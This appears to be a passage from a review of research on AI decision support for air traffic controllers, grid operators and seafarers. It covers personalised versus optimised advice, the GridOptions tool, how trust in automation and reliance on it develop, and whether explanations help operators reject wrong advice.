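The improvement is the acceptance rate multiplied by the difference in quality between the advice and the operator's own solution. Advice that copies the operator perfectly has *g* = *o*, so it improves nothing, even if the operator always accepts it. In the table below, the operator's own solutions are good 95% of the time. The highest acceptance rate is close to the one in MUFASA for a controller's own solutions, and the lowest is close to the one for a colleague's. The other figures are invented.

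| Advice | Accepted | Good when followed | Good outcomes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the operator | 75% | 95% | 95.0% |
| Compromise between copy and optimum | 70% | 98% | 97.1% |
| Optimised | 57% | 99% | 97.3% |

The optimised advice comes out slightly ahead although operators reject it most often. If its acceptance fell to 50%, the compromise would be better.

Personal advice can still be useful for reasons the formula leaves out. It may save time, and a model of a controller's usual solution could outperform the same controller at the end of a night shift. Operators who check advice will also accept good advice more often than bad, so the formula underestimates the value of every kind of advice.

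Nunes and colleagues planned a hybrid that would draw on both a personal and an optimised model. In the guidelines that came out of MAHALO, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) similarly advise designers to optimise solutions and then adjust them to the individual where feasible and appropriate. They also want designers to test personal advice against the usual performance targets, even when controllers are consistent enough for a model to copy.

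### Learning one person's habits

Before MAHALO, van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues tested whether software could learn to predict an individual's decisions (*Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, 2020). Their twelve participants knew something about air traffic control but had no experience as controllers. Each guided simulated traffic through 40 planned conflicts over 80 minutes, with all aircraft at the same altitude.

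For each person, the researchers trained three neural networks on pictures of the solution space diagram, the coloured ring that showed MUFASA's controllers which headings would lead to a conflict. One network predicted the type of instruction (a turn, a change of speed or a direct route to the exit), another its direction and the third its rough size.

Van Rooijen and colleagues found that the personal models predicted decisions reasonably well, and better than general models trained on everyone's data. They also predicted consistent people better than inconsistent ones. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable. If a person turns aircraft right in 60% of identical situations and left in the rest, the best possible prediction is correct only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who turns right in 95% of them. The researchers did not show participants the predictions, so they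 could not tell whether people would have accepted them as advice.

### The MAHALO trials

MAHALO put personal, group and optimised advice in front of professional controllers. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report that 34 took part. They discarded two participants' data because of errors and analysed 18 controllers in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 16.5. (Cocchioni and colleagues give the total once as 35 and once as 36.)

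Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice, seeing each of six traffic scenes six times. The researchers had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, as van Rooijen and colleagues had done, but the networks performed too poorly because they had too little data. Each network had to choose among sixteen ranges of heading change, so 36 solutions provided an average of about two examples per range. Van Rooijen's networks chose among only two or three categories.

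The researchers therefore built the personal models by hand. They looked for consistent patterns in how each controller had solved each repeated conflict and based that controller's advice on them. The learned group model worked adequately because it could draw on 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden. For the optimised advice, a program trained by reinforcement learning adjusted the settings of an existing conflict-avoidance formula to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

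Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise software that handled routine traffic, detected conflicts and recommended turns. They met two of the earlier conflicts nine times each, so that every controller saw each kind of advice at three levels of transparency:

- The plainest display showed only a line for the recommended heading.
- The middle display added the solution space diagram.
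- The fullest display also explained the solution in text, including how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest.

Controllers could accept the turn as given, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only controllers in Sweden could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft, so the Italian acceptance figures don't measure how many controllers would have preferred to do that. After each response, controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice, how closely it resembled their own solution and how well they understood it. They rated their workload at the end of the run.

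The two conflicts differed in the angle at which the aircraft converged. The table shows the main results.

| Country and angle | Acceptance | Agreement | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised advice mostly accepted as given, personal and group advice mostly nudged | Highest for optimised advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Italy, 134° | No significant difference | Depended on the display | No significant difference | Rose as advice became less personal |
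| Sweden, 68° | Personal advice mostly accepted as given, optimised advice often nudged, group advice often nudged or reversed | Higher for personal and optimised than for group advice | Group advice seemed less clear | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group advice mostly accepted as given, optimised advice often nudged or reversed | Higher for personal and group than for optimised advice | Optimised advice seemed less clear | No significant difference |

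Some of these differences are weak. The Swedish ratings of understanding varied across the nine combinations of advice and display, but no two combinations differed significantly. The same holds for workload in Italy, where the largest gap was between personal and optimised advice. Controllers responded significantly faster to personal advice than to group advice in only one of the four cases, the 68° conflict in Sweden.

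The Italian result at 68° is the hardest to reconcile with the case for personal advice. Controllers there rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice modelled on them. They also changed it less, and their final instructions altered the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. In Sweden the averages for the same conflict were 2.02 for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice, but this difference was not statistically significant.

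Westin and colleagues offer two explanations. The personal models were based on only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how much distance they left between aircraft. The optimised advice also differed greatly between the two countries, because the researchers had given the program different options. In Italy it came about 20 seconds into the scene and proposed a turn of around 15 degrees, which left 6.6 or 7.7 miles, depending on the conflict. In Sweden it came after 96 to 114 seconds and left more than 10 miles. The trials therefore cannot show whether Italian controllers were more open to optimised advice or received a version they liked better.

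Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which the Swedish results support but the Italian results do not, at least for personal models as rough as these. They also conclude that group advice brings no added benefit in acceptance or agreement, but the Swedish controllers clearly agreed with it more than with optimised advice in the 134° conflict.

### Why the preferred distance mattered

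A clearer pattern appeared when the researchers looked at how much distance each controller liked to leave. When controllers resolved conflicts unaided, their average distances tended to fall into two clusters. The researchers split each country's controllers into two equal groups, according to whether their usual distance was closer to or farther from the optimised advice, and compared how the groups responded to that advice.

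In the 134° conflict in Italy, with the fullest display, the closer group accepted more of the advice. The median change to the planned distance was zero in that group and 2.57 miles in the farther group. In the same conflict in Sweden, the median was 1.05 miles in the closer group and 3.24 miles in the farther group.

Controllers can easily disagree about how far apart to keep aircraft. In every conflict the aircraft were on course to collide, so the controller had to decide how much distance to put between them. A wider margin leaves more room for error but lengthens the detour, while a narrower one may need closer watching. Any distance above the legal minimum is defensible, so a controller who prefers 10 miles has a reason to adjust advice that leaves 7, even when the advice picks the right aircraft and direction.

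This also helps to explain why more transparency did not raise acceptance, as the researchers had expected it to. It had no overall effect, and acceptance was if anything slightly lower. The fullest display stated the planned distance, so controllers could easily see that it differed from their own. In the Italian 68° conflict, when controllers saw only the heading line, the farther group agreed with the optimised advice more than the closer group did. With the fullest display, the closer group agreed more, although this second difference was not significant.

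The evidence is exploratory because the researchers formed the groups after seeing the data. The difference between groups was sometimes very small, with controllers 1.0 mile from the advice in one group and those 1.1 miles from it in the other. Seven measures, four combinations of country and conflict, and three displays allow 84 comparisons. About four of these would be significant by chance, and the paper reports eleven. Ten of the eleven favour the closer group, which chance would not readily produce, although the measures overlap.

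If the pattern holds, developers could personalise advice with far less data than a full model of a controller needs. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers set a few values, especially the distance, and having the system optimise the rest. Software could also estimate the distance from past decisions. If a controller's distances typically vary by 2 miles around their average, six solutions are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.8 of a mile (2 divided by the square root of 6). Six solutions are much weaker evidence of whether the controller favours a particular aircraft or direction.

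### Evidence instead of a recommendation

The psychology of decisions gives another reason to doubt that an assistant should offer a single recommendation, however well matched. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. According to Miller, most decision software behaves like Bluster, and its explanations only support an answer it has already given. People then either ignore the answer or fixate on it.

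Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which works more like Prudence. The software may narrow the options to a few plausible ones, but it doesn't have to rank them. The user picks an option to examine, and the software presents the evidence for and against it. It also compares any two options on request. In Miller's medical example, the software reduces seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. For one of them, it lists bleeding and scarring as evidence for the diagnosis, and itching and an asymmetric shape as evidence against it.

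The proposal rests partly on a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Experienced operators also start from an intuition, so software that tests their idea would fit the way they already work.

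Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes effort. The method is for important, infrequent decisions where there is time to explore, so it suits planning tomorrow's power grid much better than separating two aircraft in the next two minutes.

Experiments have given mixed support for offering evidence instead of recommendations. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when the software gave evidence for and against each option than when it recommended one. They also relied on the software less, but were slightly more likely to disregard it when it was right.

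In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 members of the public to judge whether a given theme linked some of the words in a set of sixteen. One group worked alone, one explored evidence without a recommendation, and three received recommendations in different forms. The AI's output was right 70% of the time. All groups were about equally accurate, but participants who explored evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received a plain recommendation.

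The groups differed in how much evidence they required before accepting a theme. If one person accepts 80% of the real themes and 20% of the false ones, and another accepts 90% of the real themes and about 34% of the false ones, the standard measure rates them as equally good at telling the two apart, but the second person requires less evidence. Recommendations led people to require less evidence, even when the recommendations came with tools for exploring alternatives. People who saw only evidence required about as much of it as those working alone.

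A control room operator who accepts too little evidence could treat a false alarm as real or order an unnecessary switch. Whether a lower standard of evidence does harm depends on which mistake has worse consequences. The experiment also suggests that adding a few alternatives beside a recommendation is not enough to get the benefits of evaluative AI. However, its participants were solving word puzzles with nothing at stake, and even those with more relevant knowledge were laypeople.

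### How GridOptions finds different plans

GridOptions, the congestion tool at the Dutch grid company TenneT, brings this approach closest to a working control room. Its developers call it a form of evaluative AI because it offers grid operators a range of plans and shows how they compare. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* how the first version produced these plans for part of the Dutch 110,000-volt grid with nine controllable substations.

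The tool changes how power flows by opening busbar couplers, the switches that join busbars within a substation. Opening one splits the substation electrically, and the power divides differently among the lines. A plan specifies the layout for every hour of the following day. The search has five steps:

1. A fast, simplified calculation estimates the load on each line for every permitted layout and hour, both in normal operation and after the loss of any one piece of equipment. No layout may have more than three open couplers.
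2. The software keeps layouts that stay within the limits for many hours in a row, and makes sure that every hour has enough of them.
3. It gives random weights to the goals, such as low line loads and little switching, and finds the plans with the lowest total cost. It repeats this with many sets of weights.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, including the best on each goal. This usually leaves 20 to 30 plans.
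5. The simulator that TenneT uses in daily operation checks the selected plans with a more accurate calculation.

The fourth step keeps the options different from one another. Without it, the best 20 plans might all switch the same substation at slightly different times, which would not help an operator who knows that substation is unavailable. In early use, fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

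Random weights can miss some good compromises. Suppose one plan scores 0 for overload and 10 for switching, another scores 10 and 0, and a third scores 6 on both, where lower is better. With any weights that add up to 1, the third plan has a weighted score of 6, while at least one of the other two scores 5 or less. The third plan therefore never ranks first, although many operators might prefer it. GridOptions reduces this problem by keeping several of the best plans for each set of weights.

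*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), a later TenneT study, shows how much a search can overlook. It examined one heavily congested day on which a single failure could have overloaded a line by as much as 44% under the standard layout. The study compared plans on line load, number of open couplers, number of changes and hours away from the standard layout. Its exact method found 83 distinct trade-offs in which no goal could improve without another getting worse. Some of these plans removed every overload with a single change of layout during the day.

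The researchers also ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters good plans. Its best version found 9 of the 83 trade-offs, and no version found a plan without overloads. An operator who saw only these results could reasonably have concluded that switching alone would not solve the problem. Groeneveld and colleagues did not test GridOptions on the same day, and their calculations used simplified physics and assumed a perfect forecast. The exact method took under three minutes, but it first needed a substantial calculation of the line loads for every layout.

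### Options that operators can absorb

Operators cannot weigh 83 trade-offs every evening, and even 20 to 30 new plans a day were too many. Viebahn and colleagues report that operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, and that calculating new plans could also take too long. The first version in use therefore used a fixed shortlist of plans. The tool calculated each day how those plans would perform, and the developers updated the list less often, for example once a month, after reviewing new plans with the operators. Using the shortlist sacrifices some quality on any particular day, but operators already know the plans.

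Operators' objections can also improve the search. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators possible layouts and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why not. The researchers turned the answers into rules that a search program can follow.

GridOptions still lacks part of what Miller proposes, because it compares plans from its own list, whereas Prudence would begin with the operator's idea. Its developers list a future extension with interactive calculations that would let operators explore other actions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also suggest that the tool could reflect an operator's decision-making style, which would add some personal advice to the list.

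### What the operators made of GridOptions

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) gave eleven small tasks in the control room to each of the eight senior operators who used the tool. Four operators completed everything without help, two asked a question near the end and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task, and the overall score was 90 out of 100. Trust averaged 69 out of 100 in a questionnaire. The operators had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but thought it could support their work.

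Three of the eight then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. They first looked at which hours and lines would be congested under the standard layout, then compared the other plans and examined the loads under the one they judged best. Sometimes they skipped the drawing of the switches because they already knew which ones the plan used. They rated usability at 92 out of 100 and workload at zero.

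The ratings are weak evidence of how the tool would perform under pressure. The researchers chose two of the three operators because they had done especially well in the first round, and the tasks were calm. The evaluation measured whether operators found the right information and used the screens correctly, not whether they chose better plans than they would have found alone. It also didn't test what happens when the tool offers poor options. Viebahn and colleagues suggest further tests of that case, as well as of stressful situations and operators who trust the tool less.

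## How operators come to trust and rely on an assistant

The senior operators rated their trust in GridOptions after calm tasks, and such ratings can change once an assistant makes mistakes. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the act of using that help. An operator may trust an assistant but have no time to use it, or distrust it but follow it anyway because there is no alternative.

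### Trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of the research on how trust changes uses a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis, reports four experiments with such a plant. It had three automatic controllers, and participants could let each one run or do its job by hand. Lee introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

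In the first experiment, the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. Lee and See describe the pattern with a first-order differential equation, which means that trust moves towards a new level quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A version for separate trials is

*new trust = old trust + r × (level the automation's performance deserves − old trust)*

Here *r* is the share of the gap that a person closes in one trial. The table uses invented figures, with *r* = 0.3 and trust on a scale of 10. The appropriate level of trust is 8 when the automation works and 4 when it is faulty.

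| Trial | Fault in the first trial only | Fault that persists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| First | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Third | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 5.0 |

After the brief fault, the person has regained only two thirds of the lost trust three good trials later, and in the meantime trusts a working machine too little. With the persistent fault, trust falls with a delay, so the person trusts a broken machine too much for the first few trials.

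Real operators depart from this curve in several ways. When a fault persists, their trust falls only until they understand the fault and learn to work around it. A fault's predictability can therefore matter more than its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. A grid operator could correct for an assistant that always overestimates line loads by 5%, but not for one that is unpredictably 2% too high or too low.

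People who start with unreliable automation trust and use it less even after it improves, while trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines. If a control room introduces an assistant early and plans to fix its faults in use, operators may still trust and use it less long after the faults are fixed. Lee and See found no single level of reliability at which trust collapses. In the studies they reviewed, the level was 90%, 70% or 60%, depending on the system.

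Researchers have also looked for a fixed order in which trust develops. Muir and Moray concluded in 1996 that trust rests first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, also describe this as a failure to replicate the original finding. Lee and See had already suggested that the order depends on what people know. Someone who has read about the machine's purpose but never seen it run can base their trust on little except faith.

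### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who can do a task by hand has to decide whether the automation would do it better. In Lee's second experiment, a statistical model combined participants' trust, their self-confidence and each person's fixed leaning towards or away from automation. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three controllers. A third experiment gave similar results with different faults and showed that the personal leanings matched participants' general attitudes to automation. Some of the model's accuracy may reflect habit, because people tend to repeat what they did in the previous trial.

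Studies outside the plant support the comparison. Drivers lost more trust in a faulty navigation aid, and used it less, in a city they knew well than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. The Shannon controllers who rejected replays of their own solutions may have had the same bias.

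Small differences in trust can grow because people learn about automation mainly by using it. Suppose two operators rate their confidence in manual control at 5.5 out of 10. One starts with a trust of 6 in a new automatic controller and the other with 5. The first operator lets the controller run and sees it work well. If it deserves a trust of 8, the formula above raises that operator's trust to 7.7 after five trials. The second operator works by hand, learns nothing about the controller and still has a trust of 5. The gap in trust has grown from 1 point to 2.7, and the two operators now habitually use the same equipment in opposite ways.

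These habits may then reinforce themselves. Working by hand keeps the second operator in practice, which supports self-confidence, while the first operator may lose skill and come to need the controller. Lee and See use this kind of feedback to explain why people often use automation either all the time or not at all. It also helps explain why trust may not fully recover after a repair, since operators who have switched to manual control don't see that the machine is working again.

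How much operators can learn about an AI assistant without relying on it depends on the assistant's job. They can check an alarm filter without using it, because the original alarms are still there to compare. But when they reject an advisory, they don't find out whether it would have worked. A control room could simulate the rejected action afterwards, so that operators who seldom follow the assistant still have some evidence about it.

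### When an alert is worth following

Trust is a rough guide to a decision that can also be put into numbers. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is right, *M* the cost of ignoring a real fault and *F* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Ignoring the alert costs *p × M* on average, and responding to it costs *(1 − p) × F*. Assuming that a response to a real fault prevents all of the loss, the operator should respond when

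*p × M > (1 − p) × F*, which is the same as *p > F / (F + M)*

If missing a fault is 99 times as bad as responding needlessly, the operator should respond to any alert with more than a 1% chance of being right.

Operators can easily overestimate *p* if they mistake the share of faults a detector catches for the share of its alerts that are right. Consider a detector that catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If there is one fault per thousand checks, 100,000 checks will include 100 faults. The detector catches 95 of them but also gives 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks, so only 95 of its 5,090 alerts, or about 2%, are right.

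| Detector and conditions | Share of alerts that are right | How many times as costly a miss must be to justify responding |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of faults, 5% false alarms, one fault per 1,000 checks | 1.9% | 52.6 |
| Same, but catches every fault | 2.0% | 50.0 |
| Same as the first, but 1% false alarms | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| Same as the first, but 0.1% false alarms | 48.7% | 1.1 |
| Same as the first, but one fault per 100 checks | 16.1% | 5.2 |

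The value of an alert depends heavily on how often the system raises false alarms and very little on whether it catches every fault. Real faults are rare in a well-run plant, so many alerts are false, as with the predictor of grid failures. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often give warnings that are mostly false.

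The burden of responding isn't fixed either. With 1,000 checks in a shift, the first detector in the table would give about 51 alerts. If each took five minutes to investigate, the operator would spend more than four hours on them and find about one fault on average. The fortieth investigation may keep the operator from something urgent, which would make *F* higher than it was for the first. Checking a second instrument is quicker. If it has the same error rates as the detector and errs independently, the chance of a fault rises from 1.9% to about 27% when both indicate one.

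When the first detector gives no alert, the chance of a fault is about one in 19,000, so its silence is much more informative than its alerts. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is responding to a warning, from reliance, which is depending on the system to give a warning when one is needed. An operator could reasonably doubt every alert from this detector and still feel safe when it is quiet.

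People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, according to Lee and See, but what they hear from others also affects how they respond. In one experiment, rumours that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowing. In a control room, colleagues' stories about an assistant may similarly affect how a new operator uses it.

### Relying too much and too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. In the formula for team reliability, over-reliance lowers *w*, the chance of staying safe when the assistant is wrong, and under-reliance lowers *c*, the chance of staying safe when it is right.

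Lee and See give examples of operators relying too much and too little on automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the potential benefits.

Over-reliance is more likely when operators have other work. People whose only task was to monitor automation detected nearly all of its failures. They missed more when they had several tasks and the automation was highly reliable, and experienced pilots did no better. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and in Lee's fourth experiment, participants also checked untrusted controllers more often. Operators who check less can miss small faults, which lets their trust grow further. People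 were better at detecting later failures after a monitoring task was returned to them for ten minutes, so brief periods of manual work may be a practical remedy.

Checking less often can be the right choice, however. If a controller fails once a year and each check takes attention away from a less reliable machine, the best schedule will leave some failures undetected for a while. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove over-reliance. If 98% of alerts are false, ignoring one doesn't prove under-reliance either. Researchers need to look at many decisions to tell whether operators rely on a machine too much or too little.

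### What questionnaires cannot measure

Trust questionnaires usually measure an operator's overall opinion of the assistant, but over-reliance and under-reliance depend on whether the operator follows its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. To measure them, researchers ask participants to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them decide again. The informative cases are those where the participant and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of interfaces for detecting attacks on drones, uses this method alongside a trust questionnaire.

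The invented example below has 100 decisions. Two operators are each right 80 times on their own, and the assistant is right 90 times. When they disagree with the assistant, the first operator always adopts its answer, while the second sometimes keeps their own.

| First answers | Cases | First operator finally right | Second operator finally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76 | 76 | 76 |
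| Only the assistant right | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Only the operator right | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Both operators get 90 answers right. The first gave up a correct answer in all four cases where only the assistant was wrong, and the second rejected good advice in four of the 14 cases where it would have helped. If the assistant became less accurate, so would the first operator. A questionnaire might show that the first operator trusts the assistant more, but neither kind of mistake would show up in a questionnaire or in total accuracy.

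Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The correlation covers good and bad advice together, so it doesn't show whether people followed the right advice.

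In some studies, people's behaviour did not match the attitudes towards automation that they reported. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people with high scores on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those with low scores. Other research found that people were more likely to reject help from automation than from a human, even though they said they preferred the automation.

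Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured it and met their criteria. Twenty of these also used subjective measures such as questionnaires. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so the better methods have produced little evidence about trained operators.

### Controllers and seafarers judge an assistant

Two recent studies collected professionals' comments on AI agents, but neither measured reliance in this way. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reported preliminary findings from sessions in which controllers thought aloud while watching two agents manage simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and plans only the next instruction. The other, Falcon, calculates and displays plans for an aircraft and all the others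 that affect it. For both agents, the screen marked the aircraft that the software treated as relevant to each decision.

The markings helped controllers find mistakes. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". In another case, the controllers could not understand why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's plans gave them more information but were harder to interpret.

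Seeing what an agent was doing did not make controllers trust it. They judged it by the standards of good controlling, and could distrust an agent whose actions were safe but clumsy. One described a growing "negativity" as an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. This resembles the gradual loss of trust in Lee's plant, although a comment is much weaker evidence than a series of ratings. The paper doesn't give the number of controllers. The controllers only watched, so they never had to decide whether to follow an instruction while they had real work to do.

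Jirak and colleagues surveyed seafarers and nautical students for *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (September 2026), showing them still images of ships at risk of collision. Participants first described what they would do, then saw the same situation with a simulated assistant's decision and explanation. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

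Participants were cautious about the assistant. They generally disagreed that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements, such as whether they could trust it. Trust was almost the same in a simple encounter and in crowded waters, and did not differ significantly by age or time at sea. Participants worried that sensors could be faulty and that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic for themselves.

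Most participants said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. This is weak evidence about reliance, because the researchers had made the assistant's decisions correct and participants' own decisions mostly matched the expected ones. Researchers would have to give seafarers bad advice to find out whether they would resist it. The use of still images and the high dropout rate also limit the results. The people who left may have been those with little interest in the assistant.

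### Blame when the result comes late

In the pasteurisation plant, a fault in one controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Participants could see which controller had failed. That could be harder in a control room with several assistants, where the result of a decision may come hours later, after an operator has taken advice from all of them.

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, March 2026) reports an experiment using a naval game. Thirty video game players took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them. Each player divided five aircraft between attacking an enemy carrier and defending their own. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw a final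 score.

The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they launched defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend launching several immediately. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. Many therefore changed the part of their strategy that affected the score less. They made this switch significantly less often after a good game. Players also moved towards more defensive strategies overall after heavy losses, but did not shift significantly after milder results.

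Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser. Players who blamed neither adviser and only wanted to keep aircraft in reserve would have acted the same way, an explanation the researchers also consider. They asked players how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyse the answers. They identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, not from a proof.

If operators misplace blame in this way, experience may not correct their trust. Suppose a forecasting assistant underestimates demand, and a second assistant recommends a switching action that would have been right if the forecast had been accurate. When a line overloads that evening, the operator may stop following the second assistant but keep relying on the first. A review that reruns the day with the correct forecast could show whether the forecast or the recommendation was at fault.

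### Whether explanations help

Designers often add explanations in the hope that operators will accept good advice and reject bad advice. For example, if the assistant recommends a switch because a line is at 97% of capacity, an operator who knows that the line's meter is faulty has a reason to reject the recommendation. But an explanation can also make advice more persuasive, and software can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

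The evidence is divided on whether explanations help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. The markings that exposed Hawk's mistake suggest that they can, as do some experiments reviewed in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). In one, showing people which features had influenced the AI led them to adopt more of its correct advice without making them worse at rejecting incorrect advice. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, several other experiments found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. A meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's prediction did not improve it further.

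In a November 2026 experiment, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, an explanation in words, or both. Explanations made decisions more accurate, mainly because participants followed the advice more often. Participants did not get better at rejecting the advice when it was wrong.

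People become more accurate just by following a fairly good adviser more often. Suppose they are right 60% of the time alone and accept good and bad advice equally often. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, accepting its advice 70% of the time instead of 50% raises their accuracy from 67.5% to 70.5%. If the adviser is right only 50% of the time, the same change lowers their accuracy from 55% to 53%.

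The separate assessments had a similar effect. People followed the advice more when the photographs and specifications led to the same conclusion, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Seeing the assessments conflict did not change people's decisions. The participants' reaction to agreement was understandable, because in practice agreement between sources is often a good sign. But relying on it is dangerous when the sources share a fault, as when two grid models use the same broken meter.

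Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tried a way to help people judge an AI's advice other than explaining it. They gave people more information about the situation before showing them the recommendation. In two online studies with 90 participants each, people decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw the positions of satellites, the weather and the angle of entry, and some also answered questions about them. Everyone then examined charts of the proposed landing and made an initial decision before seeing the recommendation.

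In the second study, the AI was right in 60% of cases and failed under particular weather conditions. People who knew the conditions agreed with its wrong recommendations significantly less often, although even the best-informed group still agreed with about 40% of them. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the charts, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement. Using the extra information also took more mental effort, and participants had no time limit, whereas a controller with two converging aircraft does.

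*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people who made more use of the AI's explanations said they relied on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. These are correlations, and sceptical people may be more inclined to check the evidence.

Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results across the wider set of measures researchers have tried, including explanations. Seven studies reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect and six reported no clear effect, though some studies fell into more than one group. Fuller displays also did not raise controllers' acceptance of advice in the MAHALO trials, but acceptance alone doesn't show whether they accepted the right advice.

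An explanation is most useful when operators can check it against information the assistant did not use. At Halden, an assistant that explained its advice by citing the stuck level gauges would have given crews another reason to wait. A display of the trend curves could have helped them see that the gauges were wrong, if they had time to look.

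## Whether operators perform better with an assistant

Trials of control-room assistants measure three outcomes. Performance covers what happens to the plant and how quickly the operator acts. Workload is the effort the task demands. Situation awareness is how well operators know what is happening, why, and what will probably happen next. An assistant can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, an operator who copies five correct steps from a screen may resolve a fault quickly and with little effort without knowing what the fault was.

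### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, measured performance in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. They divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23, each with more support than the one before:

- The baseline group had alarms in no order of importance and procedures on paper.
- The paper group had the same procedures, but colours showed the priority of each alarm.
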